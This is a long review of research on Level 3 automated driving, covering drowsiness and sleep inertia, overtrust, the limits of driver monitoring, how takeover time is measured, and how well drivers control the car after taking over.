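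A Level 2 driver on an empty motorway must monitor the road with little else to do, but a Level 3 driver can relieve boredom with a film or a podcast. The activity that takes a driver's attention off the road may also keep them awake. Banning non-driving tasks would leave Level 3 users with nothing to do and no duty to monitor, which could make them more likely to fall asleep.

According to research cited in *The arousal paradox in critical task performance in automated driving*, people who are short of sleep tend to lose accuracy more than speed, while the reverse is true of people who have just woken up. A tired driver might therefore take over promptly but do the wrong thing, a mistake that takeover times alone would not show.

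### Sleep

Sleep inertia is the groggy period after waking, when people think slowly and their brain activity still partly resembles sleep. It tends to be worse after deeper sleep, and worse when something wakes a person than when they wake on their own. N1 is the lightest stage of sleep, N2 is deeper and takes up about half the night, and N3 is the deepest.

In the experiment with the reclining seat and the 30-second countdown, 24 participants came to the simulator in the evening after about four hours' sleep the night before. Each made three drives, with 20, 40 or 60 minutes to sleep before the takeover request. When the request came, they were in sleep stage N1 on 10 drives, N2 on 34 and N3 on 3. They were awake on 20 drives, and the recordings from the other 5 were too noisy to classify.

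The average takeover time was 16.4 seconds, more than half of the countdown, with a standard deviation of 6.4 seconds. A driver who took that long with a ten-second budget would have a takeover buffer of about minus six seconds. The comparison is a little unfair because the seat had to bring the driver upright, and the straight, empty road gave no visible reason to hurry.

In an earlier analysis of the same experiment, drivers were especially slow to respond after waking from N1, the lightest stage of sleep, while the delay after N2 and N3 was not statistically significant. But they made more driving errors after N2 and N3. The N1 result is based on only ten awakenings and could easily change in a larger study. The errors after N2 and N3 are more worrying, because a driver who has been in deeper sleep could take over before the deadline and then drive badly.

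During the takeover, drivers who had been in N2 or N3 sleep had nearly twice as much delta activity, the slow brain waves typical of deep sleep, as drivers who had been awake. Yet in the first 30 seconds of manual driving, the sleepers' hearts beat faster, averaging 104 beats per minute compared with 91 for the drivers who had been awake. The researchers suggest that the stress of having to drive while still half asleep raised the sleepers' heart rates.

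One recommendation is to avoid waking drivers from N2 or N3 sleep, or else to give them enough time to recover. Under aviation guidelines, pilots should wait 15 to 20 minutes after a nap before returning to duty. On an Air Canada flight in 2011, a first officer went back to work less than a minute after waking, and investigators named sleep inertia as the main cause of an incident that injured seven passengers. Few takeover requests could give drivers 15 to 20 minutes' notice, which is a strong reason to forbid sleep at Level 3.

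### Too much trust

A driver can be awake, unoccupied and looking straight at a hazard and still fail to act. Victor and colleagues showed this in *Automation Expectation Mismatch* (2018), which reports three test-track experiments with a total of 106 drivers. The car drove very reliably for 30 minutes behind another vehicle. That vehicle then moved out of the lane and revealed either a stationary car or a garbage bag, which the drivers' own car did not deal with.

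Of 76 drivers, 21 (28%) hit the object while looking at it. Reminders to supervise had kept drivers' eyes on the road and their hands on the wheel, but neither the reminders nor explicit instructions about the system's limits and the driver's responsibility prevented these crashes. The researchers concluded that the drivers had expected the car to act and did not understand that they needed to act themselves.

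This was supervised automation, like Level 2, and the car issued no takeover request. The 28% is therefore more relevant to hazards for which a Level 3 car issues no request. A Level 3 driver who happens to look up and see an overturned lorry has even more reason to assume that the car will brake. The figure does not estimate how often Level 3 drivers would crash after a request, because a request would have removed much of the doubt about who had to act.

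Google described a similar experience outside the laboratory. In 2012 it lent employees cars with an early motorway system for their commutes, after they had promised to watch the road the whole time. By Google's account, video from inside the cars showed that some did not, including one who turned round to search the back seat at about 65 mph (105 km/h). Google concluded that people trust such a system very quickly once they see it work, and it set out to build cars that need no driver. The account is an anecdote from a company explaining its strategy and gives no rate of inattention, but the drivers had promised to pay attention and knew that the technology was experimental.

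Drivers may pay more attention when the automation occasionally fails. *Towards Context-Aware Modeling of Situation Awareness in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2024) reports that participants had higher situation awareness when the automation made errors than in error-free drives. They may have been checking whether the car would react to a hazard, or whether the automation had switched off after they took over.

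Bainbridge rejected the idea of building some failures into industrial plants because operators would stop trusting the system, which is also a reason for carmakers not to do it.

### Whether longer drives make takeovers worse

Takeovers seem likely to get worse the longer the car drives itself, because vigilance fades within half an hour, drowsiness takes time to set in, and each uneventful kilometre gives the driver more reason to trust the car. The crashes on the test track also came after 30 minutes of faultless automated driving, but this alone doesn't show whether drivers would also have crashed after five minutes.

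However, the sleep experiment provides evidence against this. The length of the nap drive (20, 40 or 60 minutes) had only a minor influence on how people drove afterwards. How deeply they were sleeping just before the request mattered much more. The participants were trying to sleep, so the result does not rule out an effect on people who are awake and slowly getting bored.

The vigilance studies are weaker evidence than they seem because they tested people who were supposed to be watching. After a minute or two of reading, most of what a Level 3 driver knew about the surrounding traffic is out of date, and another hour of reading can hardly make that worse. On this reasoning, situation awareness should decline early and then level off, while the risk of falling asleep keeps growing.

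Drive length alone is therefore probably a poor guide to a driver's alertness. A 30-minute limit on automated driving would interrupt alert drivers and miss those who had fallen asleep after ten minutes. It would make more sense for the car to check the driver's condition, if it can.

### What driver monitoring can detect

A camera facing the driver can track the driver's eyes, eyelids, head, hands and posture. At Level 2, software can use this data to warn drivers when they look away. Merat and colleagues think the only use for driver monitoring at Level 3 is to check that the driver is present and receptive to a takeover request. They add that, in practice, drivers may have to keep monitoring the car to stay receptive. If so, drivers cannot have the free time that Level 3 is supposed to give them.

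Even eye tracking is unreliable. The simulator experiment in *Adaptive automation* switched automation on and off according to whether drivers were looking at a second screen. The eye tracker sometimes failed to detect their eyes, and it worked less well for some drivers than for others. The researchers used filters of 1.5 and 4.5 seconds to bridge short gaps such as blinks. A longer filter prevents false alarms but delays real ones, and a car at 130 km/h travels 162 metres in 4.5 seconds.

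False alarms annoy drivers and can be dangerous. Tesla drivers quoted in *A conceptual framework for automation disengagements* described warnings to put their hands on the wheel when their hands were already there, and one said the system would then disable itself. Those warnings relied on sensing pressure on the wheel. A camera could have shown that the drivers' hands were there, but any monitoring system that wrongly registers a driver as absent can cause an unnecessary handback.

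The harder limit is that a camera cannot record what drivers understand, only where they look. Many of the drivers who crashed on the test track had their eyes on the object, so a camera would have rated them as attentive. Mental load is also hard to observe. In the experiment with the blue box, drivers' own ratings of their spare capacity predicted takeover time better than gaze measurements did.

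Sleep is the easiest state to detect because the driver's eyes are closed. A driver who has just woken up is harder to identify, since their eyes are open and they may be sitting upright with both hands on the wheel. Adding a heart-rate sensor could make detection worse, because the drivers who woke from deeper sleep had faster pulses and might register as the most alert. It would be better for the car to record that the driver's eyes were closed a minute ago and allow for the recent sleep.

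Some researchers would rather have the person drive and the computer serve as backup. A simulator study with 91 participants, co-authored by de Winter, compared people supervising automation with people who did the driving while an eye tracker monitored them for distraction and the computer took control only when needed. The car did not announce that this backup was active, so that drivers would be less inclined to rely on it. This approach keeps the person in the loop for most of the trip, but it also requires them to drive.

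## How long drivers take to resume control

Studies have found average takeover times ranging from less than one second to almost twenty. Much of this variation comes from how researchers measure takeover time and how long they give drivers to respond, so it reflects human ability less than it appears to.

### When the clock stops

Almost all researchers measure takeover time from the takeover request, but they choose different endpoints. Kuehn, Vogelpohl and Vollrath, in *Takeover Times in Highly Automated Driving (Level 3)*, recorded several of these endpoints in the same takeovers. They divided 60 people aged 20 to 76 into four groups in a driving simulator. One group drove manually, one supervised the automation, one read newspaper articles on a tablet, and one played Tetris on it. The simulated car drove at up to 120 km/h on a motorway, and each person met five situations that the automation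 could not handle. The table shows the time by which 90% of the highly distracted drivers had completed each step.

| Step | Time until 90% of drivers had completed it |
|---|---|
| Look at the road | 3–4 s |
| Put hands on the wheel and feet on the pedals | 6–7 s |
| Switch off the automation | 7–8 s |
| Look at the mirror and the speedometer | 12–15 s |

These results could support a takeover time of anywhere from four to fifteen seconds, depending on which step counts as resuming control. Switching off the automation is the only step that is a deliberate input, so the relevant figure is seven to eight seconds. Some of the drivers probably then drove for several seconds before they looked in a mirror. Drivers who had been using the automation looked at the mirror and speedometer up to five seconds later than those who had been driving manually.

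An international standard, ISO 21959, ends takeover time at the start of manual driving. Liang, Calvert and van Lint (2026) note in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, a review of 100 articles, that some researchers take this to mean the driver's hands are back on the wheel, and others the first conscious input. A hand on the wheel is easy to film, but it shows only that the driver is physically ready. In two experiments cited in the review, the time drivers took to become physically ready hardly changed between situations, so measuring only to that point could hide the difference between an easy takeover and a hard one.

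Researchers most often count an input as conscious when the driver turns the steering wheel by 2 degrees or presses the brake pedal by 10% of its travel. Gold, Damböck and colleagues (2013) used these limits in *“Take over!” How long does it take to get the driver back into the loop?*, and many others have adopted them. Smaller steering movements only stabilise the car, and a lighter press of the brake hardly slows it. The choice of threshold can change the measured takeover time by several seconds, as it did in the experiment that compared lights, beeps and seat vibration.

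Other researchers require a 4-degree turn of the steering wheel, a steering speed of 10 degrees per second, or the press of a button. Shi (2024) lists these and other definitions in *Non-driving related tasks in the context of Level 3 driving automation*. Some researchers use the 2-degree turn to mark when the driver's hands return to the wheel, while others determine this from video. Two published average takeover times can therefore differ even if the drivers behaved identically.

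### Five seconds' warning and seven

Gold and colleagues studied how early a car must ask a driver who is neither driving nor monitoring the road to take back control. They tested 32 BMW employees, with an average age of 28, in a simulator that moved with the car. The car drove at 120 km/h in the right-hand lane of a motorway while the participants did a visually demanding task on a screen. The experimenters had told them that the system was flawless and needed no monitoring.

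After about 14 minutes, the vehicle ahead swerved into the next lane and revealed a crash. The car issued a takeover request at the same moment, either five or seven seconds before it would reach the crash. The researchers excluded four people whose attention was drawn to the crash scene, leaving 15 drivers with five seconds and 13 with seven.

| First deliberate input | Average with 5 s warning | Average with 7 s warning |
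|---|---|---|
| Braking | 2.06 s (SD 0.34 s) | 3.10 s (SD 0.66 s) |
| Steering | 2.27 s (SD 0.66 s) | 3.65 s (SD 1.33 s) |

(SD is the standard deviation, a measure of how much drivers differed from one another.)

Drivers given two extra seconds of warning began to steer an average of 1.4 seconds later, so the takeover buffer grew only from 2.7 to 3.3 seconds. The spread between drivers also doubled.

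The drivers given seven seconds were presumably no less capable than those given five, since the experimenters drew both groups from the same pool of employees. They were slower because they had more time. A takeover time measured in an emergency shows roughly how fast people can start to act, while one measured in a calmer situation also includes time they choose to take.

Another group drove the same route manually, without a warning sound. When the crash came into view five seconds ahead, they reacted after 1.23 seconds on average, about half the time that drivers coming out of automation needed. But that average covers only four drivers. It excludes a fifth driver, who changed lanes 3.7 seconds before the crash came into view and would lower the average to 0.24 seconds.

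### Handovers without a hurry

A driver may have no reason to hurry when taking over at a motorway exit or the end of an approved stretch. In *Takeover Time in Highly Automated Vehicles*, Eriksson and Stanton (2017) studied such handovers by having 26 people use an automated car in a simulator at 70 mph (113 km/h), once while reading a newspaper and once while monitoring the system. From time to time, the car prompted them to take control or give it back, with no hazard ahead.

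Drivers took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to resume control, according to Eureka Magazine's *Takeover time in driverless cars crucial to safety*. At 70 mph, a car travels about 60 metres in the shorter time and 800 metres in the longer one. Drivers took longer when they had been reading, and their times varied more.

If the exit is a minute away, a driver can reasonably take 25 seconds to finish a paragraph, fold the newspaper and adjust the seat before taking the wheel. That delay becomes a problem if the designer has used average takeover times from emergencies to decide how early to issue the request. The University of Southampton reported in *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017) that the researchers recommended designers consider the whole range of times.

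### What 129 studies found

*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019) combined 129 studies with 4,556 participants in total. Most studies tested several conditions, so they supplied 520 average takeover times. These averages ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with a mean of 2.72 seconds.

The shortest and longest takeover times came from very different experiments. In one of the experiments with the fastest responses, participants only had to brake when a conspicuous red stop sign appeared, and they took 0.87 seconds on average. In the experiment with the slowest responses, the car counted down the last 60 seconds before automated driving ended.

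Zhang and colleagues first compared conditions within the same experiment to find out what makes drivers take over faster or slower. These comparisons provide the best evidence about causes because the simulator, procedure and definition of takeover time stay the same.

| Comparison | Change in average takeover time | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Long instead of short time budget | +1.35 s | Statistically significant |
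| Handheld device | +1.33 s | Statistically significant |
| Second takeover instead of first | −1.00 s | Statistically significant |
| Takeover request instead of none | −0.58 s | Statistically significant |
| Hands-free visual task instead of no task | +0.29 s | Statistically significant |
| Sound instead of light alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Vibration instead of light alone | −1.41 s | Five or fewer studies |
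| Eyes closed instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Predictable instead of unexpected request | −0.54 s | Five or fewer studies |
| Other traffic instead of an empty road | +0.49 s | Five or fewer studies |

A statistical model fitted to all 520 averages estimates the effect of each factor while holding the others constant. For an urgent Level 3 takeover with an audible request, a hands-free visual task and no other traffic, the estimate is 2.15 seconds. It rises to 2.71 seconds if the driver is holding the device, or to 2.58 seconds if there is other traffic but the driver's hands are free. The effects multiply, so a driver who is holding the device in traffic would take about 3.25 seconds on average. If the first situation is not urgent, the estimate is 3.43 seconds.

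These effects have the same direction in the model and the direct comparisons, but their sizes differ. Holding a device adds 0.56 seconds in the model's urgent example and 1.33 seconds in the direct comparisons. Either delay would matter with a time budget of seven seconds, but neither estimate is precise enough to set such a budget.

The type of signal made less difference than the table suggests. In the model, drivers respond about half a second faster to an audible request than to one without sound. An experiment by Yoon and colleagues, included in the review by Liang and colleagues, tested seven combinations of light, sound and vibration with two tasks. Average times ranged only from 1.88 to 2.56 seconds, while the standard deviation within each condition was between 0.80 and 1.35 seconds, so times varied more between drivers than between signals. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues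 compared, signals that indicated where the hazard was did not shorten takeover times, although they might help drivers choose the right manoeuvre.

### What the driver was doing

Drivers who are holding something take longer to resume control because they have to put it away and move their arms before they can steer. In an experiment that Zhang and colleagues cite, these movements took longer than noticing the request and thinking about it. In the meta-analysis *Overall effects of non-driving related activities’ characteristics on takeover performance*, Shi and Bengler (2022) similarly found that takeover times were longer after tasks that occupied the hands, kept the eyes off the road or required a different kind of thinking from driving.

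Gold and colleagues found no significant difference between drivers who held a tablet and drivers who used a screen in the centre console. With 28 drivers in total, though, they could easily have missed a difference of half a second.

Talking slows drivers much less. In an experiment by Körber and colleagues, which the 2026 review also includes, younger drivers with no other task took an average of 2.58 seconds to resume control in light traffic and 3.52 seconds in dense traffic. A phone conversation added between 0.14 and 0.38 seconds, depending on the traffic. Dense traffic slowed them more than the conversation did, probably because they had to check for gaps before acting.

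Zhang and colleagues also found no significant effect of mentally demanding tasks, which seems to conflict with the blue-box experiment, where drivers with little spare capacity took longer to act. But Zhang and colleagues could only classify each task as mentally demanding or not. The same memory task can overload one driver and bore another, and a group average doesn't show that difference.

The tasks that slow drivers down are also the ones they like. When Shi observed people on a test track who believed the car was driving itself, they spent the most time using smartphones and reading. Zhang and colleagues recommend banning handheld tasks wherever a takeover could be urgent and suggest a mounted display as a safer option. Drivers would have to accept that they may watch a film on the car's screen but not on their own phone.

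### Practice and age

Drivers resumed control a full second faster in their second takeover than in their first. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people took part in more than one condition, so the average takeover time of 2.72 seconds includes many takeovers by people who had just practised.

Owners of Level 3 cars get plenty of practice at routine handbacks, such as at the end of a traffic jam, but little at urgent ones. Their first urgent request may come after months of uneventful driving, whereas participants in an experiment have usually tried out the signal a few minutes earlier. A participant's first takeover is a better guide to how an owner would respond than the average of several, though even the first may be too optimistic. Zhang and colleagues suggest that preparing and training drivers would achieve more than designing new kinds of takeover request.

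Zhang and colleagues found no consistent effect of age on takeover time in six experiments that compared age groups, even though older people generally react more slowly. In most of these experiments, the groups' average ages were several decades apart. Across all the studies, average takeover times were slightly longer where participants were older. This may be because universities test students in simple simulators, while companies test middle-aged drivers in more elaborate ones, often with different scenarios.

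Experiments differ on whether older drivers take longer to resume control. Körber and colleagues found no significant difference between younger and older drivers in urgent takeovers. In an experiment by Li, Blythe and colleagues (2018), drivers read before a non-urgent takeover, and younger drivers took 3.61 seconds on average, compared with 4.33 seconds for older drivers. Zhang and colleagues suggest that older drivers may compensate for slower reactions by driving more cautiously or becoming less absorbed in other tasks. Few experiments include people over 80, so a finding of no difference does not show that age has no effect.

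### Why a short average can mislead

Drivers often take over quickly because they are in danger, so a short takeover time does not show that they were ready. Zhang and colleagues rated the urgency of each situation and found that the average takeover time was 2.25 seconds for high urgency, 3.03 seconds for medium and 3.95 seconds for low. More than half of the 520 averages they used came from highly urgent situations, so the overall average of 2.72 seconds largely reflects emergencies.

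Eriksson and Stanton found the same pattern in an earlier review of 25 studies, where drivers took longer to resume control when they had more time to do so. With the most common time budgets of 3, 4, 6 and 7 seconds, the average takeover times were 1.14, 2.05, 2.69 and 3.04 seconds respectively. A carmaker could therefore shorten its drivers' takeover times by warning them later, but this would make the car more dangerous. For this reason, Zhang and colleagues argue that a short average takeover time should not necessarily be a design goal.

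The average also doesn't show how long the slowest drivers take, and they are the most likely to crash. Zhang and colleagues found a correlation of 0.82 between the mean and standard deviation of takeover time across the 397 conditions for which they had both figures. Anything that slows the average driver therefore tends to increase the differences between drivers. If holding a phone adds half a second to the average, it probably adds more for the slowest drivers.

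Takeover times are also skewed, because nobody can respond in less than zero seconds but some people take much longer than most. The younger readers in the experiment by Li, Blythe and colleagues took 3.61 seconds on average, with a standard deviation of 1.79 seconds. If their times followed a log-normal distribution, which is common for data with a long tail of high values, half of them would respond within 3.2 seconds, but one in twenty would need more than 7 seconds and one in a hundred more than 9.6. An average below four seconds can therefore include some much longer takeovers, though these figures are only illustrative because the true shape of the tail is unknown.

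The slowest drivers may take longer to resume control than experiments suggest. Researchers left drivers who did not react before the simulated collision out of the average. The time budget also limits the takeover times they can measure. In an experiment with five seconds' warning, a driver who needed eight seconds would hit the obstacle first and be left out of the results.

Zhang and colleagues warn that their analysis cannot show how likely a crash is or what time budget is safe, and that accidents may come from extreme cases, such as a driver who has fallen asleep. Others have still used their average takeover time of about 2.72 seconds as a safety limit. In a paper on track tests of two Level 2 cars, Li and colleagues call this the minimum a driver generally needs to regain control safely. But a large share of drivers took longer, and the figure measures when drivers began to act, not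 whether they did so safely.

### Newer reviews

The 2026 review by Liang and colleagues supports the view that no single takeover time fits all situations. They identified 23 factors that affect takeover time, many of them connected, so it is hard to change one in an experiment without changing others. They calculated an average takeover time of 2.65 seconds for experiments that had led to a recommended time budget. This is very close to the other review's 2.72 seconds, but it is weak confirmation because both reviews draw on the same field of mostly simulator experiments.

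A meta-regression relates differences in studies' results to differences in their design. In one covering 51 studies of Level 2 and Level 3 driving, each extra second of time budget went with a takeover time that was 1.8% longer. At that rate, raising the budget from 7 to 15 seconds would add only about 15% to takeover time, whereas going from high to low urgency adds about 60% in the model by Zhang and colleagues.

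Two of its results are in the opposite direction from theirs. Takeover times were 37% longer with urgent requests, and they fell by 11% with each step from free-flowing to heavy traffic. Drivers may pay more attention when the road is busy, which could explain the effect of traffic. But Körber and colleagues varied the traffic directly and found that drivers took longer in heavier traffic. Their experiment is better evidence than a comparison between studies that also differed in other ways.

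The same analysis shows how easily such comparisons can mislead. Takeover times were 14% longer in studies with unequal numbers of men and women. The imbalance itself can hardly have slowed individual drivers, so some other difference between the studies probably explains the longer times. The surprising result for urgent requests may have a similar explanation.

### Evidence from real cars

Zhang and colleagues analysed 129 studies, only five of which used real cars. They found that the realism of the simulator had no significant effect on takeover time. However, they grouped the five real-car studies with 40 that used simulators with moving platforms, so their analysis could not show whether takeover times in real cars differed from those in good simulators.

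Simulators could bias measured takeover times in either direction. Drivers who know they cannot be hurt may respond more slowly. But they also know they are in an experiment, have just practised and often expect something to happen, which should make them faster. Kuehn and colleagues note that times from simulators correlate well with times from real vehicles, so a task that slows drivers in a simulator probably also slows them on the road, though the number of seconds could differ.

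The largest set of real-world takeovers comes from companies testing automated cars. Favarò and colleagues (2019) analysed 1,143 takeovers from four manufacturers, and Liang and colleagues report that average times by manufacturer ranged from 0.83 to 3.10 seconds. They calculated an overall average of 1.14 seconds. This must give more weight to manufacturers with more takeovers, because a simple average of four figures with that range could not be lower than 1.40 seconds. The overall average therefore probably reflects mainly a few companies with fast drivers and many takeovers.

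The gap between 1.14 and 2.72 seconds, which Liang and colleagues present as a difference between real cars and simulators, is more obviously explained by who was driving and what they were doing. The people in the test cars were trained drivers supervising the automation, so they had no film to stop or phone to put down. In the studies that Zhang and colleagues combined, Level 2 takeovers were also faster, averaging 2.14 seconds compared with 2.80 seconds at Level 3 and above. The test-fleet figures show how fast attentive professionals can take over and should not be used as an estimate for someone reading e-mail.

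Shi's experiments came closer to ordinary Level 3 use. A second driver, hidden in the back of a Volkswagen Caddy with another set of controls, simulated the automated driving system. The participant sat in the driver's seat and pressed a button on the steering wheel to start it. When asked afterwards how the system worked, none of the participants guessed that a person had been driving.

In one of these experiments, 38 people rode through a staged traffic jam on a test track at up to 60 km/h. Each took over three times, after playing Tetris, after reading a text and typing a summary, and after watching a documentary. They were fastest after Tetris. Kuehn and colleagues had chosen the same game because they expected it to be hard to put down. Shi attributes the faster takeovers to a similarity between Tetris and driving. Both require people to judge shapes and positions, so the mental switch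 is smaller.

Five of the 38 participants (13%) took more than ten seconds to resume control. The sample is small, so the true share could plausibly be anywhere from about 6% to 27%. Each participant made three takeovers, so the share of takeovers that were slow may be lower than the share of participants who were slow. A hidden driver kept the car moving until the participant pressed the button, so a slow response had no immediate consequences.

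Even so, these were sober, awake people who had received individual instructions shortly before the ride. United Nations rules also require at least ten seconds between the takeover request and the start of a minimum risk manoeuvre. In a car that used this minimum, the manoeuvre could have begun before those five people took over.

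## How well people drive after taking over

Takeover time is measured up to the driver's first deliberate input, but a driver who has made that input is not necessarily in control. *Post-Takeover Proficiency in Conditionally Automated Driving* (Gruden, Tomažič and Jakus, 2024) describes an earlier experiment in which some drivers pressed the brake pedal, which switched off the automation, and then did nothing else to prevent a collision.

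Other drivers switch to manual and then wait before using the controls. Peng, Chen and Chen (2022), in *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk*, had 30 people watch videos on a tablet while a simulated car followed another at 80 km/h. When the takeover request came, they took an average of 3.1 seconds to press a button that switched off the automation. They then took another 3.9 seconds on average, and 21.2 seconds in one case, to make their first substantial use of the pedals or steering wheel.

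Some drivers had no reason to act sooner. The delay after the button press averaged 5.3 seconds when the car in front kept a steady speed and 2.7 seconds when it braked hard. But a car at 80 km/h covers about 60 metres in 2.7 seconds, and during that time neither the automation nor the driver was doing much about the braking car ahead.

### What the measures record

Researchers use many measures of takeover quality, and each can make a poor takeover look good.

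| Measure | What it records | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Minimum time to collision | How close the car came, in seconds, to hitting something ahead | Danger to traffic behind or alongside |
| Peak acceleration | The harshest braking or swerving | Whether the situation called for it |
| Lane deviation | How much the car wandered in its lane | A driver who has not started to steer |
| Mirror checks | When the driver looked for other traffic | Whether the driver understood what was there |
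| Choice of manoeuvre | Whether the driver braked, steered or accelerated | How well the driver did it |
| Crashes | Takeovers that failed outright | Near misses |
| Time to stable driving | When steering or speed settled | Whether the driver could handle a second hazard |

In *Towards standardized metrics for measuring takeover performance in conditionally automated driving*, Cao, Zhou and colleagues reviewed 71 papers that measured both the speed and the quality of takeovers. The most common measures of quality were variation in lane position (19 papers) and minimum time to collision (17). Only seven papers counted collisions, and three timed the driver's first glance at a side mirror. Researchers also used the same name for different measures. For example, most took the lowest time to collision during the whole manoeuvre, but some took its value at the driver's first input.

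Drivers score better on minimum time to collision when they brake hard. Suppose a driver at 120 km/h starts to brake 150 m from a stationary car, with another vehicle following 50 m behind. The driver behind takes 1.5 seconds to react and then brakes at 6 m/s².

| Driver's braking | Distance left to the stationary car | Minimum time to collision | What happens behind |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 m/s² | 11 m | 2.4 s | The following vehicle stops in time |
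| 8 m/s² | 81 m | 4.5 s | The following vehicle hits the driver's car |

These figures are illustrative, but they show that the more dangerous takeover can get almost twice the score. Liang and colleagues make the same point about speed, noting that a driver can take over quickly by braking abruptly, which puts pressure on the vehicles behind. In their experiment with the blue box, they therefore recorded the peak steering angle, acceleration and deceleration as well as the minimum time to collision.

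Peak values have a different weakness, because they don't show how long the danger lasted. In the experiment in *The Identification of Non-Driving Activities with Associated Implication on the Take-Over Process*, the car issued a takeover request after it had drifted 1.5 m off course. It went on to drift about 2.8 m on average, whatever the driver had been doing. But drivers without another task returned to a safe position in 4.16 seconds, compared with 4.74 for those who had been watching videos and 4.96 for those who had been reading the news.

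The choice of manoeuvre is hard to score because the right choice depends on the traffic. Drivers tend to brake first, especially when they have less time. A validation study for the *PADA-AD Test*, a standardised takeover test, found this when it cut the warning from 8 to 5.5 seconds. Yet at high speed a driver can still steer round an obstacle when it is too late to stop. Steering is the better choice only if the next lane is free, which the driver has to check.

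### How long driving takes to settle

*Transition to manual* (Merat, Jamson and colleagues, 2014) gives the best-known estimate of the time to stable driving, 35 to 40 seconds. The estimate is based on 37 experienced drivers in a moving simulator at the University of Leeds. The car drove itself at 70 mph (113 km/h) along a gently curving motorway. On one drive, the automation switched off after each six-minute stretch and became available again a minute later. On another, it switched off whenever the driver had looked away from the centre of the road for ten seconds.

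The researchers divided the first minute of manual driving into five-second periods. For about the first ten seconds, drivers made few steering corrections and the car stayed close to its line. Then the corrections rose sharply and the car began to wander, most of all between 10 and 15 seconds after the automation switched off. Both measures levelled out after 35 to 40 seconds, by which time a car at that speed has travelled more than a kilometre.

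The first ten seconds were probably calm because the car was already in the middle of its lane, not because the drivers had good control. A car in that position will stay there for a while even if nobody does anything, so researchers who measured only those seconds would have concluded that the drivers took over smoothly.

Merat and colleagues reported that drivers also did better when the automation switched off on schedule. They kept their eyes on the centre of the road more steadily and drove slightly faster, whereas the eyes of those who had been looking away moved erratically for up to 40 seconds. However, lane deviation did not differ statistically significantly between the two drives. Drivers made more small steering corrections after the scheduled switch-offs, which the researchers interpreted as better control, but other researchers treat a related measure, frequent reversals of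 the steering wheel, as a sign of distraction.

The unscheduled switch-offs were less predictable and always happened while drivers were looking elsewhere, so the comparison cannot separate the effects of these two differences. Level 3 drivers are more like the drivers in the unscheduled switch-offs, since the system is meant to let them look elsewhere. The paper's statistics imply that the analysis over time covered only 20 drivers for lane position and 24 for steering corrections.

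Gruden and colleagues found that drivers settled much sooner. They combined two experiments, with 30 and 28 drivers, in which a simulated car drove through a town while the driver played a number puzzle on a phone. The car usually gave five seconds' warning before the driver had to take over for a crossing, a complicated junction, a school area or parking. Across 704 takeovers, braking and gaze settled about 2 seconds after the driver took over, steering after 8 seconds, and speed after 8 to 10.

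The drivers' heart rates took longer to settle, more than ten seconds, and their skin conductance, which rises with sweating and stress, had still not settled when the measurements ended. A driver who looks steady may therefore still be tense, and Gruden and colleagues suspect that such a driver would react worse to a second surprise.

Part of the gap between 8 and 40 seconds arises because the studies started timing at different points. Merat and colleagues started when the automation switched off, about ten seconds before most drivers began to correct their steering, while Gruden and colleagues started when the driver took over. The roads also differed, and the speed limit at the start of the town route was 50 km/h. The most important difference is how long the researchers kept measuring. Gruden and colleagues counted a measure as settled once it no longer differed significantly from any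 later period, and their last period began 12 seconds after the takeover, so they could not have found a settling time of 35 seconds.

Other experiments they cite mostly fall in between. In three experiments, drivers told to say "stable" once they felt in full control did so after averages of 11.5, 22.7 and 28.7 seconds. Another analysis found that the probability of unsafe driving did not fall significantly until 20 seconds after the takeover request. In a further experiment, about a quarter of drivers spent more than ten seconds of every minute outside their lane for over five minutes, which an average settling time would not show.

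Ordinary steering therefore probably takes between 10 and 40 seconds to settle, and the longer times are more likely on a fast road after an unexpected handback. The 40-second figure is not a fixed property of human drivers.

### When drivers start to look around

Steady steering is weak evidence that the driver knows what the other cars are doing. Vogelpohl, Kühn and colleagues (2018) argue in *Transitioning to manual driving requires additional time after automation deactivation* that drivers need extra time after switching off the automation. In the experiment with newspapers and Tetris that Kuehn and colleagues reported, distracted drivers checked the mirror and speedometer several seconds after switching it off.

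A driver can therefore be in sole charge of the car without knowing its speed or what is behind it. If the takeover calls for a lane change, the driver needs that information most at this point. But a driver facing an obstacle has good reason to look at it first, so a late glance is not always a mistake.

Anticipating hazards takes more than a glance in the mirror. The driver has to notice that a van is closing in and work out that it will soon be alongside. How long this ability takes to return is less certain than how long steering takes. In one experiment cited by Gruden and colleagues, drivers' situation awareness was best with 16 to 30 seconds' warning, which suggests that it recovers more slowly than the first glances do.

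### Conditions that make takeovers worse

Non-driving tasks are the best-supported cause of poor takeovers. Weaver and DeLucia (2020) combined 51 experiments in *A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Takeover Performance During Conditionally Automated Driving* and found that these tasks made takeovers worse, particularly when they used the same resources as driving. Reading, for example, occupies the eyes, which drivers need to find a gap in traffic. They found only weak evidence that shorter time budgets impair takeovers and no effect from giving drivers extra information during the takeover.

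The number of crashes gives a better idea of how much worse takeovers become, but only eight of the 36 simulator studies that Soares, Lobo and colleagues (2021) reviewed in *Takeover performance evaluation using driving simulation* reported it. In four of those eight, nobody crashed. In the other four, between 0% and 60% of takeovers ended in a collision, depending on the time budget, the task and where drivers looked.

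Soares and colleagues sorted the experimental conditions into four groups with similar designs. Two of the groups had nearly the same average takeover time, about 2.6 seconds, but very different crash rates.

| | Group with more crashes | Group with fewer crashes |
|---|---|---|
| Average crash rate | 15.4% | 1.7% |
| Conditions with a compulsory task | 70% | 51% |
| Conditions with no task | 6% | 32% |
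| Average time budget | 6.7 s | 5.8 s |

Measuring only takeover time would have missed this difference. Shorter warnings cannot explain it, since the group with more crashes had slightly longer warnings. Tasks are a plausible explanation, but these comparisons are between different experiments, and crash rates were available for only 18 conditions in the two groups. The 15.4% figure comes from experiments designed to be difficult, so it does not predict how often Level 3 drivers would crash.

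Comparisons within a single experiment provide stronger evidence. In a study that Soares and colleagues include, Zeeb and others classified drivers by how they divided their gaze between the road and a task. Drivers with the riskiest pattern crashed in 45.0% of cases, compared with 15.2% for those with the safest. In another experiment, drivers were distracted in 70% of the cases where a car left its lane. In three further experiments, drivers crashed more often as their task became harder.

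The type of distraction may affect when driving problems appear. Gruden and colleagues describe work by Choi and others in which mentally demanding tasks delayed the required lane change, while visual tasks made drivers' steering less steady afterwards. An experimenter who stopped recording at the lane change would have missed the effect of the visual tasks.

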